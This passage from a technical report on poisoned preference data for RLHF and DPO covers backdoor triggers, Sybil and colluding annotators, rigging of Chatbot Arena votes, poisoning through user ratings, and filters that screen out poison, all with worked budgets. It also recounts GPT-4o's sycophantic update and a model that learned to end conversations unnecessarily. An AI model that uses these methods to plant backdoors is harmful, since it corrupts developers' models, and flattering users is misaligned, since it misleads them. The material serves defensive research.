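where s_A and s_B are the answers' scores, σ is the logistic function and q is the annotator's reliability. At q = 1 the annotator follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which still allows for honest disagreement. At q = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and at q = 0 they are systematically reversed.

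One standard way to fit the model goes as follows:

1. Give every annotator the same reliability, say 0.9, and fit the scores to the labels.
2. For each label, let m be the chosen answer's score minus the other's. The probability that the annotator reported faithfully is qσ(m) / ( qσ(m) + (1 − q)σ(−m) ).
3. Set each annotator's q to the average of these probabilities over all their labels.
4. Refit the scores with the new reliabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

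Suppose the scores put one answer ahead by 2. In step 2, a label for that answer gets a probability of 0.99, and a label against it gets 0.55. If the scores stay the same, an annotator who reverses every such label drops from 0.9 to 0.55, then to 0.14 and 0.02. After that, the model treats the annotator's labels as reversed, so the attack adds useful information.

Crowd-BT needs several labels per item. When labels are few, it adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one, which keeps the item scores from becoming extreme. In preference data, every prompt has its own pair of answers, so a team would probably have to take the answers' scores from a reward model.

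### When weighting helps the attacker

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) describes attackers who answer some tasks correctly to earn high reliability scores, then give wrong answers on the tasks they target.

The earlier example shows how well this could work. Under random assignment, only 5% of the pairs that each person ranks contain the trigger. An attacker could answer all the others correctly and have a measured accuracy of 95%, compared with 75% for honest annotators. In its simplest two-choice form, Dawid-Skene weights a vote from someone with accuracy u by log( u / (1 − u) ). The attacker's vote then has a weight of 2.9 and an honest vote 1.1, so one attacker outvotes two honest people. At least one of the three rankers is an attacker on 14% of prompts, so the attackers would control about 303 triggered comparisons, instead of 15 under equal votes.

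This is an extreme case, because the attacker must be much more accurate than the honest annotators. To outweigh two annotators with 75% accuracy, the attacker needs accuracy above 90%. A team can prevent this by capping the weights so that no annotator can outweigh two others.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested optimized attacks of this kind on tasks with numerical answers, such as rating the sentiment of a text. When 10% of workers were malicious, the attack substantially increased the errors of two methods that weight workers by reliability. One defence divided each item's raters into groups, averaged the ratings within each group and took the median of the averages. Another removed workers with a suspicious influence on the result. Both reduced the damage, but each text in one of the datasets had ten ratings, and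 three labels per comparison leave little to divide into groups.

### The cost of removing people who disagree

Removing unreliable annotators can change what the model learns about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

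The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people, counting a prompt as harmful when most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 changed prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed about 11%.

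The filter removes more permissive annotators, which makes the standard of harm stricter. Some of them may have held a considered minority view, which the ratio can't detect. Someone who rates one question about self-harm as harmless and another as dangerous has high variance within that theme, but may be making a distinction that others missed. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so this filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular social group. A filter based on agreement with the majority would remove minority views more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

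Filtering can also strengthen attackers who pass the test. If 5% of annotators were attackers and filtering removed half of the honest ones, attackers would make up 9.5% of those left. They would then hold a majority on 2.5% of triggered prompts, more than three times as many as before.

### Catching an annotator who is honest except on the trigger

An attacker who lies only when the trigger phrase appears can pass every check described so far. Ordinary check questions do not contain the phrase, the attacker labels repeated items the same way twice, and the few false labels hardly affect an overall reliability score. Assigning writing and ranking to different people and taking majority votes still limit the harm, because neither measure depends on identifying the attacker. But a team that bought its data may lack the first protection, because the vendor may have let the same people write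 and rank.

If an annotator mislabels only comparisons that contain a trigger phrase, the team can ask other people to relabel a sample and compare agreement separately for each phrase. Suppose an annotator labels 1,700 comparisons, always prefers the harmful answer in the 212 that contain the trigger, and otherwise behaves like everyone else. A second annotator would agree with this person on 57.8% of all comparisons instead of 62.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,180 relabelled comparisons, more than two-thirds of the annotator's total. Among comparisons with the trigger, agreement drops to 25%, and about 16 relabelled comparisons are enough. Since the team doesn't know the phrase, it would have to test many candidates and set a stricter threshold. Allowing only one false alarm in 100,000 raises the number to about 55, still well within the 212 available.

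Bugakova and colleagues offer a way to build such a test into the reliability model. In their model, factorBT, an annotator sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature, such as which item is on the left. Fitting the model gives an estimate of each annotator's reaction to each listed feature. The method needs a small change to handle triggers, because a trigger is in the prompt and so is the same for both answers. The feature would have to combine the trigger phrase with a separate estimate of which answer is more harmful. The team would also have to list the phrase among the features, so the method suits recurring odd phrases better than triggers made of common words.

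Annotators who rank other people's prompts may also notice an out-of-place word, and a button for reporting strange text takes little work to add.

The team could also build check questions from an annotator's own prompts by pairing each prompt with a clear refusal and a plainly harmful answer. An attacker who chooses the harmful answer fails the check, and one who chooses the refusal gives a correct label for the trigger. This would work only if the attacker couldn't tell the check from ordinary work. Neither Liu, Cai and colleagues nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested it.

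## Limiting fake accounts, colluding annotators and open user feedback

Majority votes protect a dataset only while attackers hold a small share of the accounts. In a Sybil attack, one party can increase its share by registering more fake annotators. In the earlier example, 2,127 prompts contain a trigger, three randomly chosen annotators rank each pair, and honest annotators err 25% of the time. If one party controls a share *a* of the accounts, a single label on a triggered prompt is wrong with probability *a* + 0.25(1 − *a*), which reaches one half when *a* is one third. With 950 honest annotators, the attacker needs 475 fake accounts to reach that share. If the attacker has more, collecting more votes per pair makes the final label less likely to be right.

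Reputation scores have the same weakness. They reward agreement, and accounts controlled by one party can agree every time, whereas two honest annotators in this example agree only 62.5% of the time. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023), a study of chatbots that learn from users' safety labels, warns that numerous and consistent trolls can overwhelm filters that rely on a good-faith majority. Its method, borrowed from automated essay scoring, inferred the right labels even when most users were consistent trolls, but did worse when most users labelled at random. Consistent liars are easier to correct for because reversing their labels gives the right ones. But the labels alone can't show which of two opposing groups is lying, so a team also needs some trusted labels.

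### What it takes to rig a public vote

The best measurements of this kind of manipulation come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker must first identify which model wrote an answer, and then votes only when the target model appears. A simple classifier based on word counts identified most models with over 95% accuracy.

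| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 3,127 votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place were under 0.2% of all votes. The attacker submits many more prompts than votes because the site rarely shows any particular model, and the extra prompts give the site a chance to notice the attack.

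*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's score. An attacker who exploited every vote could improve a model's ranking with a few hundred votes. With 20,000 votes and full knowledge of which models were answering, the attacker raised the target about ten places on average, compared with four when using only the target's own contests. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by about one place.

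Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can avoid it by voting at random in those contests.
- **Testing each account against normal voting.** This caught random voters. But when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.
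- **Discarding votes that contradict past results.** Even the strictest setting left the target six or seven places higher. Unlike the other two, this defence does not depend on linking votes to a person, so extra accounts do not weaken it.

The first of the two leaderboard studies also found that attackers could pass the account test by copying the published ranking in contests whose outcome didn't matter to them. It suggested publishing slightly false scores so that anyone copying them would stand out, but adding enough noise to catch attackers also made the ranking less useful. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to rig its votes.

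### Making accounts expensive

The same study gives a formula for the cost of an attack. If the attacker needs N actions, each account allows m of them, an account costs c₁ and an action costs c₂, the total is

⌈N/m⌉ · c₁ + N · c₂ + the cost of preparation,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without defences, preparation made up nearly all of the cost of rigging the leaderboard, and the researchers put it at $440. Someone poisoning preference data doesn't even need the classifier, because the answers themselves show which one is harmful.

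Identity checks, such as requiring a verified phone number or an established social media account, raise c₁ because an attacker has to obtain many of them. Most honest users already have one, so they pay nothing extra, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Puzzles that separate humans from bots raise c₂, but only up to the price that commercial solving services charge.

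Limits on each account reduce m. For the poison budgets estimated earlier, the attacker would need this many accounts:

| Comparisons allowed per account | DPO, selected poison (212) | PPO, random poison (2,127) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 43 |
| 10 | 22 | 213 |

A low limit on comparisons per account offers little protection if accounts are cheap. At a hypothetical $10 each, 22 accounts cost $220. The limit also has to cap how many of each account's comparisons enter the training set, because an attacker can wait out a daily limit. A low limit suits public feedback better than paid annotation. At ten comparisons per person, collecting harmless-base would have taken over 4,000 people, whereas about 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's data.

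Colluding accounts are hard to find by looking for similar votes, because two accounts rarely label enough of the same comparisons. If 1,000 people labeled harmless-base, with three ranking each pair of responses, two given accounts would share a quarter of a comparison on average. To check all 499,500 pairs of accounts with about one false alarm, the team would need each pair to share some 28 comparisons, and could flag only pairs that agreed on every one. It could give everyone a common set of questions, but fake accounts would answer honestly unless the questions contained the trigger. Shared payment details, devices or working hours are probably better evidence. None of these checks would stop an attacker who can afford to hire real people.

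### Poisoning a model through its own ratings

Feedback from the users of a deployed model is the source most exposed to attack, since anyone can open an account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attack through thumbs-up ratings described earlier, Hillel and colleagues used prompts that asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. Near-even odds help the attack because an attacker can't upvote a falsehood the model never writes, and upvoting one it always writes would teach it little. The prompts also worked on GPT-5, a leading model at the time, which produced the false statement 43% of the time.

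The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned, using KTO.

| Planted content | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | 51–65% | Hardly ever |
| False financial news | 81% | Hardly ever |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the invented animal in 5% of trials and the false news in 34%. The higher figure for the animal comes from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to corrupt.

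The right-hand column shows the limits of the attack. The model could already write insecure code, so the ratings only had to make it more common. Getting the model to include a new "fact" unprompted took far more data, and even with 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings poisoned, the "fact" appeared in only 16% of answers.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack on the invented animal with DPO, again poisoning 10% of 2,000 pairs. The model chose the falsehood in only 11% of two-option questions, compared with 51–65% with KTO. The experiment shows that DPO doesn't block the attack, but not that it is as vulnerable as KTO.

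Diluting the poisoned ratings did not help much. When 100 of them were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false news in 73% of trials. This supports the earlier cautious assumption that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share.

All of these results depend on the company training on ratings with little checking. The researchers built the datasets themselves and put every poisoned rating into training. If a company sampled only one rating in a hundred, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 100 into training, which would take 1,000 accounts at ten ratings each. The prompts are also easy to spot because they contain the text the attacker wants to reward. Discarding ratings whose prompts specify the answer would probably stop the attack in its published form.

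### Deciding which users to believe

A company can give paid annotators check questions, but it can't choose what its users ask, so early work compared users' labels with a model's predictions. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used labels from simulated users to train a small classifier to recognize unsafe messages. Half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%. Removing individual suspicious examples reduced it to 19%, and also removing users with too many suspicious examples reduced it to 12%. Meta planned to filter feedback on its public chatbot by user for this reason, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

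The filters failed against trolls who sent only subtle unsafe messages and marked all of them safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% against these trolls. Five of the six filters raised that rate, and the sixth left it unchanged. These trolls are the closest match to a jailbreak attacker, who also picks the prompts and always gives the same false label.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way to test users without controlling their questions. The company generates the two answers with different models, one known to be better. Attentive users should prefer the better model's answers more often than careless users do. If μ is the rate at which fully attentive people prefer the better model, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

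½ + η(μ − ½).

At μ = 0.74, an attentive user (η = 1) picks the better model 74% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 does so 55% of the time. The company has to measure μ separately, for example by having experts label a few dozen pairs, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly careless with μ = 1. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's η and estimating how η varies across all users.

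Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. After DPO on the filtered data, the model's win rate against its untrained version was one to six percentage points higher than after DPO on all the data. When the two answers came from equally good models, filtering did not improve the win rate.

A patient attacker could earn trust under this system. Suppose the attacker labels 45 comparisons honestly and poisons five. Even if all five false labels favour the weaker model, the attacker picks the better model about 67% of the time, which gives an estimated η of 0.69. In one of Cai and Li's simulated populations, that is higher than the η of about 31% of users, so the attacker would survive a filter that removes the bottom 20%. If the false labels favour each model equally often, the estimate is 0.9, higher than the η of 85% of users. The method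 is designed to detect carelessness and assumes that a user's attentiveness stays the same across prompts.

Delayed trust, in which a new account's ratings don't count until it has built up a record, makes an attack take more work, but a patient attacker can still succeed. If each account gives 50 labels, five of them false, supplying 212 poisoned comparisons takes 43 accounts and about 1,900 honest labels, which the attacker could have a language model produce. The delay is more useful if the company keeps old ratings linked to accounts, so that it can remove all of an account's ratings once it discovers the fraud. Limiting how many ratings one account may contribute on a single topic would also help, because an account can't raise that limit by rating honestly on other topics.

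### Annotators who exaggerate

Some annotators want more influence over a model than honest labels would give them, even though they don't want to sabotage it. Standard RLHF gives them a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that RLHF combines conflicting preferences much like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, and that people who understand the rule can gain by lying.

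*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no labeler can expect to get a final model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labelers report. Its example of a method that fails has two labelers and two possible answers. The first answer scores ½ on each of two qualities, and the second scores ¾ on the first quality and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first quality and labeler 2 only about the second. If both are honest, the first answer wins because it has the higher total (1 against ¾). If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second quality, the two labelers' weights on it cancel out and the second answer wins, which raises labeler 1's satisfaction from ½ to ¾ and lowers labeler 2's from ½ to 0.

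Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing this can make the model much worse. With k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best model in average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election. By a classic theorem of voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and each can leave nearly everyone dissatisfied. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a randomized version as its main example, where the rule picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but a party with a third of the accounts would have a one-in-three chance of dictating the result.

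The theorem describes the worst case, which Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid by adding assumptions. Their method fits a separate reward model to each labeler and takes the median of each weight across labelers. It then picks the language model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Labelers gain little by exaggerating because a median ignores how extreme the outlying values are. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features in the reward model and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. With 4,096 features, as in Llama 2 7B, and the roughly 1,700 comparisons of a busy harmless-base annotator, that factor is about 1.5, so the guarantee offers little protection at this scale. The guarantee also requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features and that the model be able to adjust its average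 on each feature independently.

Strategyproofness is a poor defence against someone planting a trigger. It removes the incentive to misstate preferences, but Rando and Tramèr's attacker wants a model that obeys the secret phrase and can carry out the attack by reporting that preference truthfully. This attacker also writes prompts, while the theory assumes the examples are fixed in advance. The median might still help, since most labelers never see the phrase and would give it no weight. But the proof covers only one labeler acting alone, and a party with more than half of the accounts controls the median.

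### Honest ratings that mislead

User ratings can damage a model even when no one is attacking it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

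OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

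*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows a similar effect more directly in a controlled experiment. It trained models to earn more "Love" reactions in a working chat service and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each. Giving the reactions more weight in training increased their number, but the most heavily optimized version also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

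Identity checks and account limits could not have prevented either result, because the ratings were sincere and came from real people. A team can limit the total weight of user ratings in the reward, which also limits what an attacker can achieve through them. It also needs tests that don't rely on ratings. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users looked good, partly because it measured success by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users had responded well.

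## Screening the dataset for poisoned comparisons

Check questions and account limits target the people who supply comparisons, but a team can also screen the comparisons themselves. A filter gives each comparison a suspicion score, and the team removes or rechecks those with the highest scores. Most of these filters come from image classification, where the model often responds unusually to poisoned images. Poisoned comparisons are harder to detect because honest annotators often disagree, so one unusual label is only weak evidence of poisoning.

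### Loss and margin

The simplest filter ranks comparisons by margin, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. Under DPO, an answer's score is β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). The training loss falls as the margin rises, so ranking by loss gives the same order in reverse. The results depend much more on which model computes the margin.

Suppose a model trained on trusted data scores a refusal 4 points above a harmful answer. An attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and flips the label. The trusted model was not trained on the trigger, so it still scores the refusal 4 points higher. Under the flipped label, the margin is −4 and the loss is 4.02, which would be among the highest in the dataset. A model trained on the poisoned data begins the same way, but it soon learns the exception because the trigger always comes with a flipped label. Once the margin reaches +4, the loss is only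 0.018. Many unpoisoned comparisons never reach a loss that low, because their labels conflict and no simple pattern explains the conflicts.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested removing comparisons from both ends of the loss ranking, using a Mistral model trained on harmless-base with 5% poison. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poison, regardless of how the attacker had chosen it. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison selected by margin, but worked poorly against poison chosen at random or by gradient.

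The difference probably comes from which pairs are poisoned. An attacker who selects by margin picks pairs in which one answer is clearly safer. In Rando and Tramèr's reward models, the trigger reversed such pairs by the widest margins, so their loss is very low. Random poison includes many close pairs whose loss does not stand out.

Even if a filter caught 60% of the 2,127 poisoned comparisons, about 850 would remain and make up 2.2% of the reduced dataset, whereas selected poison had a visible effect on DPO at 0.5%. If the surviving poison is as potent as the rest, an attacker facing a filter that catches a share d of it must supply 1/(1 − d) times as much to have the same effect. Catching 60% would raise the number needed from 212 comparisons to 530, which two annotators could still supply.

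A trusted reward model won't have learned the trigger, but it will disagree with many honest labels. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7B model agreed with 73% of held-out labels, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger, so it would disagree with about 27% of honest labels and 73% of randomly flipped ones. If harmless-base contained 212 random flips, a team that flagged every comparison with a negative margin, where the model disagrees with the label, would catch about 155 of them, along with some 11,400 honest comparisons. Flips the attacker selected with a reward model should be easier to spot, since they would have the most negative margins. That holds only if the team's model ranks pairs much as the attacker's did, and the top-ranked pairs overlapped little between the models that Pathmanathan and colleagues compared.

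Wu and colleagues, who flipped labels to promote one particular answer, also found that several existing defences against other kinds of poisoning did little to stop this attack.

### Outliers in representations and gradients

Other filters look for comparisons that the model processes differently, whether or not their labels are plausible. The spectral method represents each comparison as a long list of numbers taken from the model's last layers and finds the direction along which these lists vary most. It then removes the comparisons that lie furthest along that direction. The method relies on the planted trigger producing a strong enough signal in the last layers to separate poisoned comparisons from the rest.

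In image classifiers, poisoned examples often separate from clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models, even when the backdoor worked and 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. They tried each of the last two layers of a Mistral model, and the 10% of comparisons the method ranked most suspicious did not contain most of the poison. A likely reason is that a classifier's last layer separates a few classes, and the trigger changes the class. A language model's last layer predicts the next word, so topic, length and style probably account for far more of the variation than a trigger does.

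Gradient clustering groups comparisons by their gradients, which describe how each one would change the model's parameters, and drops small, isolated groups. It assumes that effective poison separates from other data early in training. In a Llama model trained with 5% poison, the mostly poisoned clusters contained only one to five comparisons each, so removing them would hardly have weakened the attack. Honest mistakes may also explain part of this failure, because an annotator who accidentally chooses the wrong response reverses the direction of the comparison's gradient, just as an attacker does by flipping the label.

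### Influence scores

An influence score estimates how a chosen test result would change if the team removed one comparison and trained again. Let T be the test result, for example the average margin of refusals over harmful answers on a set of test prompts. For a comparison z in a dataset of n,

change in T from removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇T · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇T and ∇ℓ(z) are the gradients of the test result and of the comparison's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value indicates that the comparison lowers the test result.

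For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so practical versions approximate it or leave it out. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, a study of models that answer questions about images, leave it out. Their score measures how much one DPO training step on z would lower T:

score(z) = −β · σ(−margin) · ∇T · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ).

They use the score in an attack, to choose which of their prepared comparisons to plant. Across three tasks, choosing by score instead of at random from the same pool raised the attack's success by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. So the score predicts which comparisons help the attack most, though preparing the comparisons contributed much more than ranking them.

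A defender has two difficulties that the attacker does not. The first is choosing T, because a good backdoor barely changes refusals on ordinary prompts, and a team that does not know the trigger can't write test prompts that contain it. The second is that the factor σ(−margin) shrinks as the model learns a comparison, falling to 0.018 at a margin of 4. A score computed at the end of training would therefore miss the poison that the model has learned best, much as the high-loss filter does. Summing scores from several points in training should reduce this problem.

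Influence scores look more useful after somebody has noticed a suspicious behaviour. T can then measure that behaviour directly, and the highest scores should point to the comparisons the model learned it from, and so to whoever supplied them.

### Features found with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to an idea that a person can recognize, such as a refusal or a hateful remark. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used them to score safety comparisons in four steps:

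1. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 comparisons and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on its activity.
2. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers.
3. GPT-4o rated how relevant these features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating.
4. They measured how far the safe features outweighed the unsafe ones in each answer, relative to its length, and subtracted the rejected answer's result from the preferred one's.

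In the comparisons with the lowest scores, the label seems to reward unsafe content. The researchers removed these comparisons, trained new reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and measured safety on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Comparisons removed | Safety score, 1B | Safety score, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% by reward-model margin | 92.8 | 94.5 |
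| 4% by safety features | 94.2 | 96.5 |

The gain over random removal is one to two points. Removing up to 10% brought no further improvement, and Shi and colleagues think this is because heavier filtering discards rare borderline cases that help a reward model generalize.

This experiment included no planted poison, so the gains come from removing ordinary bad labels. A separate experiment used the same score to choose which labels to attack, and flipping the top-scoring 0.5% cut the 1B model's safety score to 83.1. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, so those flipped comparisons would fall to the bottom of the ranking. The filter should catch them easily, as long as its features come from a model that has not trained on the poison.

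A poisoned reward model can also contain a trace of the trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined one that had learned Rando and Tramèr's backdoor from data with 10% poison. A classifier using the autoencoder's features distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for one using the raw activity. This fits the failure of the spectral method, since the trace is present but other information makes it hard to detect.

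The classifier learned from examples of the same attack, so a team using it to filter a dataset would already need to know what kind of trigger to expect. If its errors fall equally on triggered and clean comparisons, it would catch about 197 of the 212 triggered comparisons in harmless-base but wrongly flag about 3,100 others. The features may be more helpful for explaining why a comparison was flagged, because the study also traced them to individual words, including the trigger.

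### What false alarms cost

Because poison is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the true ones. If p is the poisoning rate, d the share of poison that a filter catches and f the share of clean comparisons that it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged comparisons that are poisoned = p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f ).

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured d and f for six detectors. They studied image-generating models, so each comparison consists of a prompt and two images. They set each detector's threshold using held-out clean comparisons.

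| What the detector looks at | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model's score for the preferred image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Clean reward model's margin | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Preferred image's distance from typical images | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| The same distance, for the difference between the two images | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| How easily random splits isolate the preferred image | 0.3% | 2.6% |
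| The same, for the difference between the two images | 0.0% | 1.1% |

A detector that flagged comparisons at random would catch 1% and 5%, so most of these are no better than chance, or are worse.

In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them poisoned, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 4,950 of the 99,000 clean comparisons. The better of the two reward-based detectors would catch 86 poisoned comparisons and miss 914, so only 1.7% of the comparisons it flagged would be poisoned. The distance detector would catch 238, or 4.6% of the comparisons it flagged. Duan and colleagues warn that even this may overstate its accuracy, because one image generator made the poisoned pictures and 18 others made the clean ones. The detector may partly have recognized the generator.

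These figures come from image models and from an attack in which the labels are correct, so they don't transfer directly to flipped labels in text. The trusted reward model in the harmless-base example would catch far more flips, 73%, but it would also flag 27% of the honest comparisons. If 1% of the comparisons were poisoned, about 2.7% of those it flagged would be poisoned. In both cases reviewers would have to look at dozens of honest comparisons for each poisoned one.

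### Poison with correct labels

In Duan and colleagues' attack, the attacker submits pairs of pictures, and honest annotators label them. One picture in each pair is clearly better, but the attacker has altered it too slightly for people to notice. The reward model's image encoder, however, encodes the altered picture as if it contained something else. Annotators correctly choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to reward the hidden content.

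People who review such comparisons usually agree with the poisoned labels. When three new annotators judged each of 120 poisoned pairs without knowing their origin, the majority chose the attacker's label in 91.7% of cases. The annotators marked only one pair as odd. A filter that keeps comparisons with wide margins and clean prompts, as some developers' quality checks do, would probably keep these pairs too.

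Jian and Yang showed that DPO has the same weakness in models that answer questions about images. A poisoned comparison might pair a picture of a green traffic light with two answers, one calling it green and one calling it red, and correctly mark the first as preferred. The attacker alters the picture so that training on this comparison makes the model more likely to call red lights green. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack worked about as well in that task as flipping labels (98.0% against 98.5%). A label check can't find it because no label is false. The damage comes from the picture's effect on the gradient, which the attacker can calculate from the public weights of the starting model.

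Randomly resizing or cropping the poisoned pictures before training did not reliably stop the attack, which still reached about 90% success in two of the three tasks when the attacker poisoned 3–4% of the data.

An attacker can't alter text invisibly, as they can the pixels of an image, but they can still write comparisons whose labels are easy to defend. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted comparisons containing praise or criticism of a named company or group and scored them with a clean reward model. We can infer from their accuracy figures how often that model's rankings would contradict the labels.

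| Kind of comparison | Anthropic's data | Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 28% | 27% |
| Planted answer beats an ordinary rejected one | 42% | 20% |
| Planted answer beats one with the opposite slant | 50% | 51% |
| Ordinary rejected answer beats one with the opposite slant | 58% | 80% |

On the Reddit data, comparisons in which a planted answer beat a rejected one looked less suspicious than honest comparisons. The attacker's language model had made the planted answer by rewriting a good one, and the clean model scored the result higher than the rejected answer. Comparisons between answers with opposite slants reveal the attack more often, but an attacker who only wants the name to appear, with any slant, can leave them out.

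Baumgärtner and colleagues consider this kind of poison hard to detect because the planted answers closely resemble the originals, but their own measurements leave some room for doubt. In Anthropic's data, the planted answers were 1.8 times as far from the preferred answers as the ordinary rejected answers were, by a standard measure of difference in word frequencies. In the Reddit data, they were three times as far. All 2,000 comparisons added to Anthropic's data also mention the same name. One planted answer, for example, ends its advice on wrinkles by praising Coca-Cola for over a century of preventing thirst. Counting names would probably expose this attack without anyone judging a label, though it would not expose a political view expressed in many different words.

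### A screening procedure

A team should begin with groups of comparisons. The phrase-by-phrase test for dishonest annotators also works on a whole dataset, with a trusted reward model in place of the second annotator. The team lists the unusual phrases in prompts and the frequent names in answers, then calculates how often the model disagrees with the labels for each one. In the harmless-base example, 212 honest comparisons that shared a phrase would produce about 57 disagreements, give or take 6 or 7. They would produce about 155 if an attacker had flipped all of them. A gap that large would stand out even among hundreds of thousands of phrases, although the same reward model is nearly useless for picking out single flips. The team can also run this test on comparisons grouped by supplier. Names that are suddenly common are worth checking even when the labels seem fine.

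The next step is to rank individual comparisons by the trusted model's margin. The threshold for flagging them should depend on how many comparisons reviewers have time to recheck. If they can recheck about 2,000 out of 100,000, the team can set the threshold at the margin that flags 2% of its trusted, held-out comparisons. The untrusted data may be noisier and produce more flags, in which case reviewers start with the most negative margins. Setting the threshold this way limits false alarms but doesn't measure how much poison the filter catches. To estimate that, the team can add known poison to a copy of its data, including random flips, selected flips and planted names, and count how many of each the filter finds.

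A third check uses a trial model trained on the whole dataset. A comparison is suspicious if the trusted model gives it a clearly negative margin and the trial model gives it a clearly positive one, since a learned trigger produces this pattern. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the two ends of the loss ranking separately and did not try this combination. Honest errors that the trial model has memorized will show the same pattern, so training it for one pass over the data is better than five.

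The team should handle a flagged comparison according to why the filter flagged it. If only its margin is suspicious, several people who can't see the original label should judge it again. Relabelling is usually better than deletion, because many flagged comparisons will be difficult ones that were labelled honestly. If all the comparisons that share a phrase or supplier stand out, the team should set that group aside and find out where it came from before anyone relabels it.

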